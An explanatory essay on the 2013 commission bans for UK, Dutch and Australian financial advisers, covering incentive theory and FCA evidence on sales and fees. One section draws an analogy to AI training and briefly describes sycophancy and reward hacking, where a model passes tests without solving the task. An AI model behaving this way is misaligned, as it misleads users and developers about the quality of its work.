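# Does removing a bad pay incentive change an adviser's behaviour? The 2013 commission bans and lessons for trained AI agents

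## The 2013 commission bans and four ways an adviser can respond

Financial advisers recommend investments, pensions and insurance to people who would struggle to choose among them alone. Until about 2013, many advisers in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia earned their income largely from commission, a payment from a product provider (such as an insurer or fund manager) to the adviser who recommends its product. Regulators in the three countries thought these payments distorted the advice, and between the end of December 2012 and July 2013 all three banned them for a large part of the market. Advice could then have improved, gone wrong in some other way, or stayed the same, because habits and beliefs formed under commission may persist without it. The bans therefore offer evidence on how far removing a bad incentive corrects the conduct it produced.

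### How commission worked

Commission usually came in two parts. The provider paid initial commission at the time of sale, as a percentage of the sum invested, and trail commission every year for as long as the client held the product. Brittain, in *Adviser charging*, an article in the British trade press, puts the standard terms at 3% initial commission and 0.5% trail. A client who invested £50,000 brought the adviser £1,500 at once and around £250 a year afterwards. Advisers had no duty to do anything in return for the trail commission. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which now regulates British advisers, firms often collected it without reviewing the client's investments or giving further advice.

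Some products paid advisers much more than others. Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014), a study for the FCA, describes investment bonds as a high-commission product, with an initial charge of up to 7.5% of the money invested. An investment bond is a lump-sum investment inside a life insurance policy. Tracker funds, which copy a market index at low cost, did not attract high commissions, and investment trusts, which are companies that invest in other companies' shares, had never paid any.

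Clients rarely saw these payments, because they came out of a single fund charge. A typical share fund charged 1.5% a year. The fund manager kept about half, roughly 0.5% went to the adviser and, if the client held the fund through an online investment platform, another 0.25% went to the platform. Many clients believed the advice was free.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, thought that commission could bias a recommendation in three ways, according to *Regulating remuneration systems* (2015), a study by the consultancy Oxera for the German insurers' association. Product bias is a tendency to recommend products that pay the adviser more. Provider bias is a tendency to recommend a suitable type of product, but from the company that pays the adviser most. Sales bias is a tendency to recommend buying or switching when the client would do better to do nothing. Oxera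 points out that a fee from the client also causes sales bias if the adviser collects it only when a transaction goes through.

Buyers who could recognise bad advice would have kept these biases in check, but advice is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after paying for it. Someone who buys a poor pension at 45 may notice nothing until 65, and by then market movements will have obscured much of the advice's effect. A 2007 FSA discussion paper, summarised by the legal news site Mondaq, argued that inexperienced customers faced complicated charges, relied heavily on the adviser, and might discover the mistake only many years later. Clients instead judged advisers by signs such as reputation and apparent trustworthiness.

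Researchers face the same difficulty. The consultancy Oxera (2018) observed that although people widely accepted that commission carried risks, few had tried to measure the resulting harm rigorously. Nobody had a good estimate of how bad the advice was before the bans, so there was no firm baseline for judging the advice that came after.

### What the British ban covered

The British reform was the Retail Distribution Review (RDR), which the FSA began in 2006. The FSA published the main rules in *Distribution of retail investments* (2010), and they took effect on 31 December 2012. Since then, a firm that makes a personal recommendation of a retail investment product to an ordinary client may accept payment only through an adviser charge, a fee that the firm sets and the client agrees to. The firm may not take commission, even if it intends to pass the money on to the client.

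The FSA also restricted some ways around the ban. Providers may not reward advisers in kind, or advance an adviser's whole fee and recover it from the client over several years. Firms should not charge more for recommending one product than for recommending another that would serve the same purpose.

Much of the old payment system survived. A client can still pay by letting the provider deduct the adviser charge from the investment, so the money may reach the adviser the same way as before. The amount may also be the same. Brittain found advisers who had kept the 3% and the 0.5% and renamed them an upfront fee and a management charge. After the reform, those advisers no longer earned more by choosing one product over another, but they were still rewarded for making a sale.

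The ban does not cover commission on mortgages, home and car insurance, or protection products, which pay out on death, serious illness or loss of income. The FSA reasoned that buyers of protection can see the premium and care about it, and that this market had produced no mis-selling on the scale of the investment scandals. For mortgages, it cited the lack of similar evidence of harm and how often borrowers switch. An adviser who sells a client both investments and life cover in one meeting can therefore still earn commission on the life cover.

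The ban also did not cover sales without advice. An intermediary that only supplied information and placed the order could still receive commission, though the FCA introduced similar restrictions for investment platforms from April 2014. The FSA foresaw that firms might give "free" advice and then take commission for carrying out the purchase, so it wrote the rule to cover both steps.

Old business was a larger exception. Under the FCA's *COBS 6.1A Adviser charging and remuneration*, the rule now in force, a firm may keep receiving commission from a recommendation made on or before 30 December 2012 if the original contract allowed it. The payments continue if the client moves money between funds inside a life policy, and even if the firm gives the client new advice, so long as the commission still relates to the old investment. Any new money the client puts in falls under adviser charging.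 In the second quarter of 2014, investment business from before the ban still supplied 22% of advisers' income, according to survey data in the Europe Economics study. The old incentive remained for these clients, and it gave advisers a reason to leave them in their existing investments.

The FCA's *Adviser charging rules* let firms set the new fee as an hourly rate, a fixed sum, a percentage of the money invested, or a mixture of these. An adviser paid a percentage earns more when the client invests more, and earns nothing for suggesting that the client pay off the mortgage instead. Firms may charge an ongoing fee only for an ongoing service, such as a yearly review, or on products the client pays into regularly.

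Advisers could also make the fee conditional on a purchase. The Personal Finance Society, a professional body for advisers, defines this contingent charging as an arrangement in which the client pays only if they buy the recommended product. It notes that the FCA considers this riskier than charging for time, but Europe Economics found that most firms had adopted it. Contingent charging preserves almost all of the sales bias, and advisers were charging this way some years later when members of the British Steel pension scheme gave up guaranteed pensions.

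The ban governs what a firm may receive, but the FSA chose at the time not to make new rules on how a firm pays its staff. So a firm with no commission income could still give its staff bonuses for volume.

### Higher qualifications on the same day

Besides banning commission, the RDR raised the minimum qualification for investment advisers from level 3 to level 4 on the national scale, roughly from the standard of school-leaving exams to that of a first year at university. Advisers also had to keep up their training every year and follow a code of ethics. New disclosure rules required firms to state their charges clearly and to say whether their advice was independent or restricted to certain products. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) presents the ban and these other changes as one package, and concludes that it is too early for a definitive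 verdict.

The other reforms in the package make it hard to tell what the ban itself did. An adviser who stopped recommending expensive bonds in 2013 may have done so because they no longer paid her commission, because studying for the new exam had taught her about cheaper funds, or because clients who saw her fee for the first time began to ask about costs. National figures from before and after the ban cannot separate these explanations. The new exams may also have changed who was giving advice, since Oxera thought the exams were likely to lead advisers near retirement to leave early.

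### The Dutch and Australian bans

The Dutch ban began on 1 January 2013 and was broader than the British one. CMS's *Extension of the prohibition on commission* (2013), a law firm's briefing, lists mortgages, life insurance, disability insurance and funeral insurance among the products it covered from the start. The government extended the ban to investment firms on 1 January 2014, but allowed some payments on funds for another year. Home and motor insurance were exempt because the authorities thought competition already protected buyers. The change was also more gradual than in Britain. According to van der Linden (2014), in *Around the World*, the finance ministry began in 2008 to cut the share of commission that advisers could receive up front, to 80%, then 70%, then 50%, and in 2009 the regulator pressed insurers to cap the total. By 2013 Dutch advisers had been adjusting for about five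 years, so a comparison of 2012 with 2013 would miss part of the effect.

Australia introduced its ban through the Future of Financial Advice laws, which firms could adopt from 1 July 2012 and had to obey from 1 July 2013. They prohibit "conflicted remuneration", which is any benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence the advice given to retail clients. This includes bonuses for sales volume and commission on investments and superannuation (the country's compulsory retirement saving). Parliament exempted general insurance and most individual life insurance, and it allowed commission under existing arrangements to continue until the start of 2021. As in Britain, the ban came with other changes, most importantly a new legal duty to act in the client's best interests.

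### Realignment, displacement, persistence and exit

An adviser who loses her commission can respond in four ways, which one example can illustrate. In 2012 a client asks an adviser to invest £50,000 for his retirement. A tracker fund would suit him best, but she recommends an investment bond that pays her a large commission. In 2013 he returns with another £50,000 and the same needs, but her fee is now the same whichever product he buys.

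If she recommends the tracker fund this time, and treats him no worse in other respects, her conduct shows *realignment*, meaning that her recommendations have moved towards the client's interest. The best evidence of realignment would come from tracking the same advisers before and after the ban and finding that they gave similar clients better advice. A fall in bond sales is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show who stopped selling bonds or whether the replacement was suitable. An adviser might pick the cheapest fund every time to leave room for a larger fee of her own. Europe Economics took this possibility seriously but could not fully settle it.

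*Displacement* means that the harmful conduct moves to a decision, product or fee that still pays. The adviser recommends the tracker fund, then signs the client up for a yearly review he does not need, or urges him to cash in a guaranteed pension because she earns a fee only if he does. A researcher who looked only at the £50,000 would record a success. To detect displacement, the researcher has to look at everything the adviser still earns money from and find that sales or fees rose there as the old bias fell. The FSA expected some of this, and in 2010 it planned to watch for firms that relabelled advised sales as non-advised, for excessive adviser charges, and for needless switching of clients between products ("churning") in the last months when switching still earned commission.

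The third possibility is *persistence*. The adviser still recommends the bond, although it no longer pays her more. She may have sold bonds for fifteen years and believe in them, or she may know the paperwork and have never learned much about anything else. The sign of persistence is an unsuitable recommendation that continues after the pay has become neutral. The bond may suit some clients, so someone has to compare the advice with the client's circumstances. Someone also has to check that the pay is neutral. In 2013 the FCA found that a significant proportion of the providers and advice firms it examined had agreements that could breach its rules on inducements, including payments with much the same effect as commission. Advisers at such firms would still have been responding to an incentive.

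*Exit* changes the average without changing anyone who stays. Suppose the adviser retires in December 2012, and the client's next adviser has always preferred tracker funds. The client gets better advice, but neither adviser has changed. If 40 of 100 advisers habitually recommend the bond and 20 of those 40 leave, the share who recommend it drops from 40% to 25%, although every remaining adviser behaves as before. Only records that identify individual advisers can distinguish exit from realignment. Exit is a real possibility in the British case, because the number of retail investment advisers fell from over 40,000 in 2011 to just over 30,000 at the end of 2012, according to FSA figures reported by Oxera. Several large banks closed or cut back their advice services around the same time, and commission was not their only reason.

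### The same question for AI models

Developers of AI models face a related problem. A chatbot acquires part of its behaviour through a *reward*, a score used in training to make some outputs more likely than others. Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that determines what the model does, and a faulty reward tends to produce a faulty policy. If the people who rate answers give higher marks to those that agree with them, training encourages *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If a program scores a coding model on whether its code passes certain tests, the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. The developer can then correct the reward and train the model further, much as the regulators corrected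 advisers' pay. Unwanted behaviour that remains after such a correction is *residual misalignment*. The model may carry on as before (persistence), or the fault may reappear in tasks that the new reward does not cover (displacement). Exit corresponds only loosely to replacing one model with another. The comparison is also limited because an adviser receives commission and can plan around it, whereas a reward changes the model during training and usually plays no part once people are using it.

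## What economic theory predicts when one incentive is removed

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied how an employer should pay someone who does several tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill pupils in whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity and writing. An adviser is in a similar position because commission rewards only some parts of the job.

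### Tasks that compete for effort

In the model, an agent decides how much effort to put into each task. Write t₁ and t₂ for the effort on two tasks, α₁ and α₂ for the pay per unit of effort on each, and C(t₁, t₂) for what the effort costs the agent in time and tiredness. The agent does best by adding effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays:

α₁ = ∂C/∂t₁ and α₂ = ∂C/∂t₂

The tasks affect each other through the cost C. If an hour on one task makes an hour on the other more costly, perhaps because the day is short, economists call the tasks substitutes. Differentiating the two conditions shows how effort on task 2 responds to pay on task 1:

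∂t₂/∂α₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

Here C₁₂ measures how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task's own marginal cost rises. The denominator is positive under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions, and C₁₂ is positive when the tasks are substitutes, so the expression is negative. Cutting the pay for task 1 therefore increases effort on task 2, even though the pay for task 2 stays the same.

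For example, let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂, and let both tasks pay 3 per unit of effort. The agent puts 2 units into each. If the pay for task 1 falls to 2.25, effort on it drops to 1 and effort on task 2 rises to 2.5. Half of the effort withdrawn from task 1 moves to task 2, and the agent stops supplying the other half.

Holmstrom and Milgrom work mainly with a more extreme case, in which the agent cares only about how much she works in total, not which task she works on. She then puts all her effort into whichever task pays more for an extra hour, and divides effort between them only if they pay the same. Suppose an adviser can spend her week looking for clients with savings to put into bonds, or for clients who might give up a workplace pension. If a regulator abolishes the pay for finding bond clients but not for finding pension clients, she will spend more of her week on pensions.

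The prediction reverses if one task makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). An adviser who finds most of her life insurance customers among her bond clients will sell less life insurance once she stops earning commission on bonds, because she will meet fewer people to sell it to.

Under a fixed wage, tasks don't compete for a worker's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because they enjoy it. A worker on a fixed wage doesn't mind how she divides that work, so she is willing to divide it as the employer prefers. If the employer starts to reward only the task that is easy to measure, the worker will neglect the others. The fixed wage can therefore be the better contract even when the employer can measure that task accurately.

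The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for the model mostly concerns how firms arrange their pay. Electronics manufacturers, for example, tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. This fits the model, but it doesn't test how a salesperson responds to a change in pay. Also, the employer in the model sets the pay for every task, whereas a regulator who bans commission abolishes one payment and leaves firms and clients to settle the rest.

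*Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2008) applied the idea to sales staff who both find customers and advise them on whether the product suits their needs. Pay that encourages staff to find more customers also tempts them to recommend the product to people it does not suit. The firm must weigh its expected losses from unsuitable sales against the cost of motivating its staff in some other way.

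### How commission changes a recommendation

In *How (not) to pay for advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) then modelled the recommendation itself. A client chooses between product A and an alternative B, either a simpler product or buying nothing. The adviser learns about the client's circumstances and estimates the probability q that A is the better match. She earns k more if the client chooses A. She loses s if the client ends up with the wrong option, where s stands for fines, lost business or concern for the client.

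If she recommends A, she expects k − (1 − q)s. If she recommends B, she expects −qs. She therefore recommends A whenever

q > ½ − k/(2s)

When both options pay her the same, k is zero and she recommends whichever is more likely to suit the customer. As the commission on A grows, she recommends A even when it is less likely to suit, and once k reaches s she recommends it to everyone.

Only the difference in pay between the two options matters here. If two products pay the same, the adviser has no financial reason to prefer either, however much they pay. But option B can also be buying nothing, and in that case a contingent charge, which the client owes only if they buy, has the same effect as a commission of the same size.

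### One client under commission and under fees

Suppose a client has £100,000 and can put it into an investment bond, put it into a unit trust (a fund that pools many investors' money) or not invest it. If the bond pays his adviser 7.5% commission and the unit trust pays 3%, she earns £7,500 from the bond, £3,000 from the unit trust and nothing if he doesn't invest. Assume also that an unsuitable recommendation costs her £9,000.

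If a contingent charge of 2.4% of the sum invested replaces commission, both products pay her £2,400, and not investing still pays nothing. The 2.4% was the average initial charge in the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), as reported by the investment platform interactive investor in *Financial advice ‘too expensive’ for most Britons*. The table shows the lowest probability of a good match at which she will recommend the option named first.

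| Choice | Extra pay under commission | Lowest probability | Extra pay under contingent fee | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond over unit trust | £4,500 | 25% | £0 | 50% |
| Bond over not investing | £7,500 | 8% | £2,400 | 37% |
| Unit trust over not investing | £3,000 | 33% | £2,400 | 37% |

The product bias is gone. Under commission she recommended the bond over the unit trust even when the odds were three to one against it, and now she recommends whichever is more likely to suit. The sales bias has shrunk a good deal for bonds but barely for unit trusts, so a client who should have kept his money in the bank or paid off his mortgage is only slightly less likely to be sold a unit trust.

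Even the first result depends on firms obeying the FSA's rule that fees must be equal for products that serve the same purpose. Oxera (2015) points out that unequal payments from the client cause product bias just as unequal commissions do.

Pension advice is a harder case because much of the adviser's income from it comes later. Suppose another client has a defined benefit (DB) pension, which guarantees him an income for life, and he could give it up for £350,000 to invest. The adviser charges an assumed 2%, or £7,000, if he transfers and nothing if he stays. A regulator who notices this bias might require her to charge £7,000 whatever she recommends, so that her initial fee no longer favours a transfer.

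But a client who keeps the guaranteed pension has no fund for her to manage. If he transfers, she can also charge for ongoing advice. At 0.8% a year, the average that interactive investor reports from the FCA, she earns £2,800 a year, or £56,000 over 20 years if the fund stays the same size and she values future fees as much as present ones. Before the reform, a transfer was worth £63,000 more to her than a recommendation to stay. Afterwards it is worth £56,000 more, so the reform has removed one ninth of the incentive.

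A bad transfer may cost the adviser far more than the £9,000 assumed above, but even at £100,000 she will recommend a transfer whenever she sees more than a 22% chance that it suits the client, compared with 18.5% before the reform. The £56,000 is a generous estimate, since the client may leave or spend the money, and the yearly reviews take up the adviser's time. Discounting the fees at 5% a year reduces the total to about £35,000, which is still five times the initial fee that the regulator made neutral.

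### Naive and wary clients

These examples treat commissions and fees as given. In Inderst and Ottaviani's full model, the product provider and the adviser set the commissions, fees and product price, and the outcome depends on what clients believe about advice.

A wary client understands the adviser's incentives. He cannot see the commission, but he suspects that part of an expensive product's price pays for a biased recommendation, so he will pay less for the advice. The provider and adviser earn most from such clients when the provider keeps the product cheap and pays no commission, and the adviser charges a fee for unbiased advice. The adviser passes part of this fee to the provider as a fixed sum. A ban on commissions has no effect in this market because none are paid.

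A naive client believes advice is unbiased whatever the product costs. Suppose she expects a 30% chance that the adviser will tell her to buy, while the true chance, because of the commission, is 60%. If the provider raises the price by £100, she expects to pay £30 more on average, so she will accept the increase if the fee for advice falls by £30. The firms collect an average of £60 for every £30 they give up, so they keep moving the charge from the fee to the price until the advice appears to be free, as it did to many British clients before 2013. A ban on commission stops this. Advice becomes unbiased, clients pay for it openly, and they are better off.

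The result for wary clients depends on the adviser being able to pass money back to the provider. If she can't, the provider has to take its profit through the product's price, which gives it a reason to pay commission to increase sales. Wary clients expect this and pay less, but the advice they receive is still biased, so a ban could help them too.

Most real clients seem closer to the naive type, in which case the model supports a ban. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of financial products in Europe, more than half of whom thought that advisers or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice. Burke, Hung and colleagues (2015) reached the same judgement about American investors in *Impacts of Conflicts of Interest in the Financial Services Industry*, a review for the US Department of Labor. They cite a 2011 survey in which 31% of investors thought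 their advice was free and another 33% did not know how they paid for it.

However, the support depends on what replaces the commission. In the model, the client pays a fee before hearing the advice, and the fee is the same whatever the adviser recommends. Most British firms chose contingent charging, where the client pays only if a transaction goes ahead, so they kept a bias that the model's fee would have removed. Dutch mortgage advice is closer to the model, because clients pay the adviser's fee whether or not they take out a mortgage (Kramer, 2018, *The impact of the commission ban on financial advice seeking*).

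Clients may refuse to pay a fee of this kind, a possibility the model leaves out. Kramer asked 1,174 people in the Netherlands to choose between taking a new mortgage with an adviser's help and arranging it themselves. 67% chose the adviser when the cost of advice was part of the interest rate, but only 55% did when it was a separate fee of roughly equal value. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that even a ban that removes the bias will leave some people without advice.

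### Gorter's extension to bank advice

A client can also get advice directly from a product's provider, such as a bank. A few months before the Dutch ban, Gorter added this choice to Inderst and Ottaviani's model in *Commission Bans and the Source and Quality of Financial Advice* (2012), a working paper for the Dutch central bank. In this model, clients who are alert to conflicts of interest go to an intermediary, who gives better advice, while naive clients prefer to go straight to the provider.

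Gorter concludes that the benefits of a commission ban may be limited. The likely reason is that a ban changes how intermediaries are paid, while the clients who most need protection deal with the provider's own staff, who receive no commission from an outside firm. How much a ban achieves depends on how many naive clients use intermediaries. Kramer takes Gorter's paper to imply that bans may lower the quality of advice, which goes further than Gorter's stated conclusion.

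*The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) models advisers who compete for clients through the information they provide. In the model, banning conflicted fees improves the information but leaves clients no better off. If the model is right, evidence that recommendations improved after a ban would not be enough to show that clients gained.

### Commission as a reason to learn

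The main theoretical argument for keeping commission also comes from Inderst and Ottaviani. The discussion so far has left out the time an adviser must spend finding out what her client needs and how a complicated product works. Nobody can easily check how hard she tried.

Suppose a specialised product suits one client in five. The adviser can find out for certain whether it suits a particular client, but this takes £2,000 worth of her time, and a wrong recommendation again costs her £9,000. Without commission, she can recommend the ordinary alternative to everyone and be wrong one time in five, at an average cost of £1,800 per client. That is less than the cost of investigating, so she doesn't investigate.

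Now add a commission of £5,400 on the specialised product. If she investigates, she avoids all mistakes and earns the commission from one client in five, an average of £1,080. If she doesn't, the best she can do is still an average loss of £1,800. Investigating is now worth £2,880 to her, so she does it. Since the commission is smaller than the cost of a mistake, she also recommends the product only to clients it suits. In this case, banning the commission would make her advice worse.

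An adviser's incentive to learn about a client rises with commission up to a point and then falls. It is greatest when the commission leaves her undecided about whether to recommend the product before she knows anything about the client, because new information is then most likely to change her mind. At a commission of £9,000, she loses nothing by recommending the product to everyone, so the investigation is worth nothing to her.

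Inderst and Ottaviani show that, when clients are wary, paying advisers some commission produces the best advice overall. The commission leads advisers to learn more, which improves many recommendations, and the slight bias it creates does little harm because it changes only those where the options were almost equally good. They think a ban is most likely to do harm where products are complex and suit few people.

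The argument is sound within the model, but it is a weak defence of commission as it existed before 2013 because it requires commissions of about the right size. Providers who set commissions to profit from naive clients have no reason to keep them to that size, and an adviser with a very large commission learns less than one with none. Regulators can also encourage learning by making mistakes more costly to the adviser. If the cost of a mistake in the example rose from £9,000 to £15,000, investigating would save her £3,000 on average, and she would do it without any commission. The tougher exams that accompanied the British ban are only a partial substitute, since they teach advisers about products but not about the individual client.

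### When to expect realignment or displacement

In these models, an adviser's recommendations move fully towards the client's interest only if her income, including fees that arrive years later, is the same whatever the client decides, even if the client decides to do nothing. She must also lose something when her advice is bad, or care about the client, because equal pay alone gives her no reason to give good advice. Reputation may not be enough. Burke and colleagues note that one model in which it keeps advisers honest assumes that investors recognise bad advice immediately, and clients usually can't.

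A salary or a fixed fee for advice can make an adviser's income independent of what she recommends. Most British firms adopted a contingent adviser charge, paid only if the client invests, which removes her financial interest only in the choice between products with equal fees. The theory therefore predicts that British advisers would stop favouring bonds over cheaper funds but would still favour investing over not investing.

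Displacement happens only if another activity still pays and competes with the old one for the adviser's time. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model on its own, abolishing commission on bonds would leave advice about pension transfers unchanged, because each recommendation depends only on the pay attached to that choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which activities compete for effort, predicts more transfers, because advisers would spend the hours they used to spend on bonds looking for clients with pensions to move. Displacement should be strongest where the new activity pays well and clients find it hard to judge.

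People often also expect displacement because they think advisers who lose income will push other products harder to replace it. This may well happen, but neither model predicts it, because both assume that an adviser's response to a fee does not depend on how much she already earns. Under that assumption, losing £7,500 on bonds would not make her any keener to earn a £7,000 pension fee.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer who cannot make the pay neutral could forbid the competing activity instead. They show that the employer may need to forbid a useful activity, even while allowing less valuable ones, if it attracts too much of the agent's time. By the same reasoning, a regulator might restrict a kind of advice that helps some clients, because advisers would otherwise supply far too much of it.

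None of these models allows past pay to affect current behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent chooses how to divide her effort once, according to current pay. Inderst and Ottaviani's adviser compares today's commission with today's penalty, so someone who has sold bonds for fifteen years changes her advice on the day the commission stops. The model also assumes that her belief q is correct. If years of selling bonds have convinced her that they suit 60% of her clients when they suit only 30%, she will keep recommending them too often even under neutral pay. Laboratory experiments have found that advice can stay biased after the bonus that caused the bias is removed.

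## UK sales and prices before and after the ban

Sales of investment bonds and expensive funds fell after commission stopped at the end of 2012, while sales of several cheaper products rose. This would be expected if advisers had recommended the bonds and funds because of the commission. The FCA published an initial review of the reform in 2014 and a longer-term one in 2020. Both contain figures on sales and prices, but neither measured whether the advice suited the clients who received it.

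### The 2014 review

The FCA commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to carry out the first review so that it would be independent. Europe Economics worked out how each rule ought to affect the market, then looked for figures that should have changed if the rule had worked. Most of these figures already existed in firms' regular returns to the FCA, in data from the trade associations of fund managers, insurers and investment companies, and in market research. The consultants also held 25 interviews with people in the industry. Separately, the FCA paid for a consumer survey by the research firm NMG Consulting and a model by the consultancy Towers Watson that compared the number of advisers with the demand for them.

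The review compares the market before and after the ban. It has no comparison group of similar advisers who kept their commission, and its figures are mostly national totals, which don't track individual advisers over time. Europe Economics therefore had to rule out other causes by argument. It also had less than two years of data from after the ban.

### Changes in what advisers sold

The largest change was in which share classes investors bought. Fund managers often sell the same fund in several share classes, which hold the same investments but have different annual charges. In January 2012, 60% of the money that ordinary investors paid into funds went into the class with the highest charge. By May 2014, that had fallen to 20%.

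Sales of investment bonds fell too. Advisers sold £1.0 billion of them through platforms in the second quarter of 2010 and £0.2 billion in the second quarter of 2014, although their total platform sales grew from £4.9 billion to £6.2 billion over the same period. Sales of tracker funds rose after the ban, with a jump at the beginning of 2013. Adviser-led sales of investment companies, which include investment trusts, rose by 50% from a low level.

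Europe Economics concluded that the ban had reduced product bias.

### Other explanations for the shift

Much of the move away from the most expensive share classes followed automatically from the ban. Before 2013, a typical share fund charged £150 a year on a £10,000 investment. The manager kept £75 and passed £50 to the adviser and £25 to the platform. Because firms could no longer take commission on new advice, managers created "clean" share classes that left it out. A client who bought the clean class might pay the manager £75, the adviser £50 and the platform £25 separately. He would still pay £150 for the same investments, but would appear in the statistics as having moved to a cheaper class. Europe Economics acknowledged that access to new classes explained part of the shift. Its interviews suggested that advisers were also pressing managers for the cheaper classes that institutions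 use, so some clients probably got a lower price.

Investment bonds avoid this problem, since a client who buys a tracker fund instead of a bond owns a different product. The main rival explanation for the fall in bond sales is that the banks, which had sold a large proportion of all bonds, withdrew from advice. Bank advisers accounted for 58% of the fall in adviser numbers between 2011 and 2014, though some of them probably found work at other firms. Barclays decided in 2011 to stop giving advice in its branches, and HSBC, RBS, Lloyds and Santander all restructured their advice businesses. If the people who sold the most bonds lost their jobs, bond sales would fall even if no adviser changed her recommendations.

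Europe Economics answered that the timing does not fit, because the banks began to withdraw well before the deadline, whereas the mix of products changed abruptly around it. It gave the same answer about platforms, which choose which products to list. Their share of fund sales grew from 35% at the start of 2010 to 56% in mid-2014, but this growth was well under way before the ban.

The argument works against slow trends like these, but less well against the rush to beat the deadline. Bond sales jumped shortly before the ban, and Europe Economics thought this might reflect both a last sales drive while commission was still available and many providers' lack of a compliant product for January 2013. Some of the bonds that advisers sold in late 2012 would otherwise have sold in early 2013, so sales would have dropped sharply at the deadline even if advisers still liked bonds as much as before.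 That effect should have worn off by the spring of 2014, when advisers' bond sales through platforms were still only a fifth of their 2010 level. These later low sales are better evidence of a lasting change than the sudden drop, although slower trends also matter more over four years.

Timing also cannot separate the effects of the ban from those of the other rules that began on the same day. For example, investment companies had never paid commission, so the new share classes cannot explain their growth. The ban may well have led advisers to recommend them, since advisers no longer lost money by doing so. But from the same date, advisers who called themselves independent had to cover the full range of retail investment products, including investment companies, and some may have been considering these seriously for the first time.

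The sales figures suggest that the reform probably changed what advisers sold. For bonds, the most plausible reason is commission, because bonds had paid advisers much more than other products. But the figures cannot show how many of the advisers who once sold bonds switched to recommending other products and how many left.

### Cheap products and the adviser's own fee

A move to cheaper products might not be in the client's interest either. The accountancy firm KPMG raised this objection in research for the FCA Practitioner Panel, which represents the firms that the FCA regulates. As Europe Economics explains it, a client may have a rough limit on what he will pay and care little about who gets the money. Product bias would then still exist but favour cheap products, because they leave more room for the adviser's own fee. Suppose the client will accept 2% a year and the platform costs 0.25%.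 A fund that charges 0.75% leaves 1% for the adviser, while a tracker fund that charges 0.15% leaves 1.6%.

Europe Economics replied that more expensive products were still selling. Funds of funds, which invest in other funds and typically charge more, still took in more money than investors withdrew, so advisers did not seem to be abandoning expensive products indiscriminately. This reply is weak because it doesn't explain why other clients ended up with cheap products, and Europe Economics itself asked for more evidence.

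In its 2020 evaluation, the FCA found that the investments in clients' portfolios cost between 0.4% and 2.0% a year, and it saw no evidence that advisers with high charges used cheaper portfolios. If advisers were choosing cheap funds to make room for their fees, those with the highest fees should have used the cheapest funds. The objection also assumes that clients keep track of the total, but only 24% of people who had recently taken advice strongly agreed that they had a good understanding of what it cost. The whole industry may still have moved to cheaper funds and raised its fees at the same time, which a comparison between firms would not reveal.

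### What clients paid

Advisers' fees did not fall after the ban. According to Europe Economics, commission on a fund had typically been 3% at the start and 0.5% a year, while after the ban advisers charged 1% to 3% at the start and 0.5% to 1% a year. Keyte, quoted in an article on the reform by the professional body CISI, thought ongoing charges were now more commonly around 1%, twice the old annual commission.

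Europe Economics illustrated the effect on a client who invests £10,000 in a share fund through an adviser and a platform.

| Charge on £10,000 | Before the ban | After, low estimate | After, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product provider, per year | £75 | £54 | £66 |
| Adviser, per year | £50 | £50 | £100 |
| Platform, per year | £25 | £29 | £50 |
| Total per year | £150 | £133 | £216 |
| Initial charge | £300 | £100 | £300 |

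Over ten years, ignoring any growth in the investment, this client would have paid £1,800 before the ban and between £1,430 and £2,460 after it, a change ranging from a saving of about a fifth to an increase of over a third. Europe Economics drew no firm conclusion about the change in total cost.

Product providers kept roughly as much of the charge as before, between about 0.4% and 0.75% a year before the ban and between 0.54% and 0.71% after it. Some did make real cuts. The fund manager Vanguard, for example, halved the charges on some of its tracker funds in 2014. The FCA announced that product prices had fallen "by at least the amounts paid in commission", but this was largely because commission had been removed from the price, so a client who then paid the same amount directly to the adviser saved nothing.

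Europe Economics attributed the high fees to weak competition. People chose advisers more on trust and reputation than on cost, and many still did not understand what they were paying. Europe Economics also thought firms had reason to charge new clients more to make up for the trail commission they were losing on old business. This would be a kind of displacement that the economic models do not predict, but Europe Economics inferred it from the lack of competition and did not measure it.

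The 2020 evaluation has better figures for the total cost. In 2019 the FCA surveyed 311 firms, which together served about a quarter of all advised clients. Clients paid their adviser an average of 2.4% at the start and 0.8% a year, plus about 1.1% a year for the investments themselves. The yearly charges came to about 1.9%, so a client with £100,000 paid £2,400 at the start and about £1,900 a year. Firms placed most new clients in the ongoing service. Automated advice, in which an algorithm recommends the investments online, cost about 0.8% a year in all, or £800 on the same sum. It usually covers less than a human adviser who looks at all of a client's finances, and in 2019 it accounted for less than 0.5% of the retail investment market.

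The 1.9% is an average over many kinds of portfolio, and it is higher than the 1.5% a year in Europe Economics' pre-ban example of a typical share fund. The figures cover different investments, so they are not directly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that the ban made it cheaper to invest through an adviser.

Many firms had also kept the old rates, a kind of persistence in the price of advice rather than in the recommendation. In the 2019 survey, 38% of one-off advice services charged 3%, the same as the standard initial commission before the ban. More than 80% of ongoing services charged 0.5%, 0.75% or 1% a year, and the FCA could find no noticeable difference between what clients got for 1% and for 0.5%.

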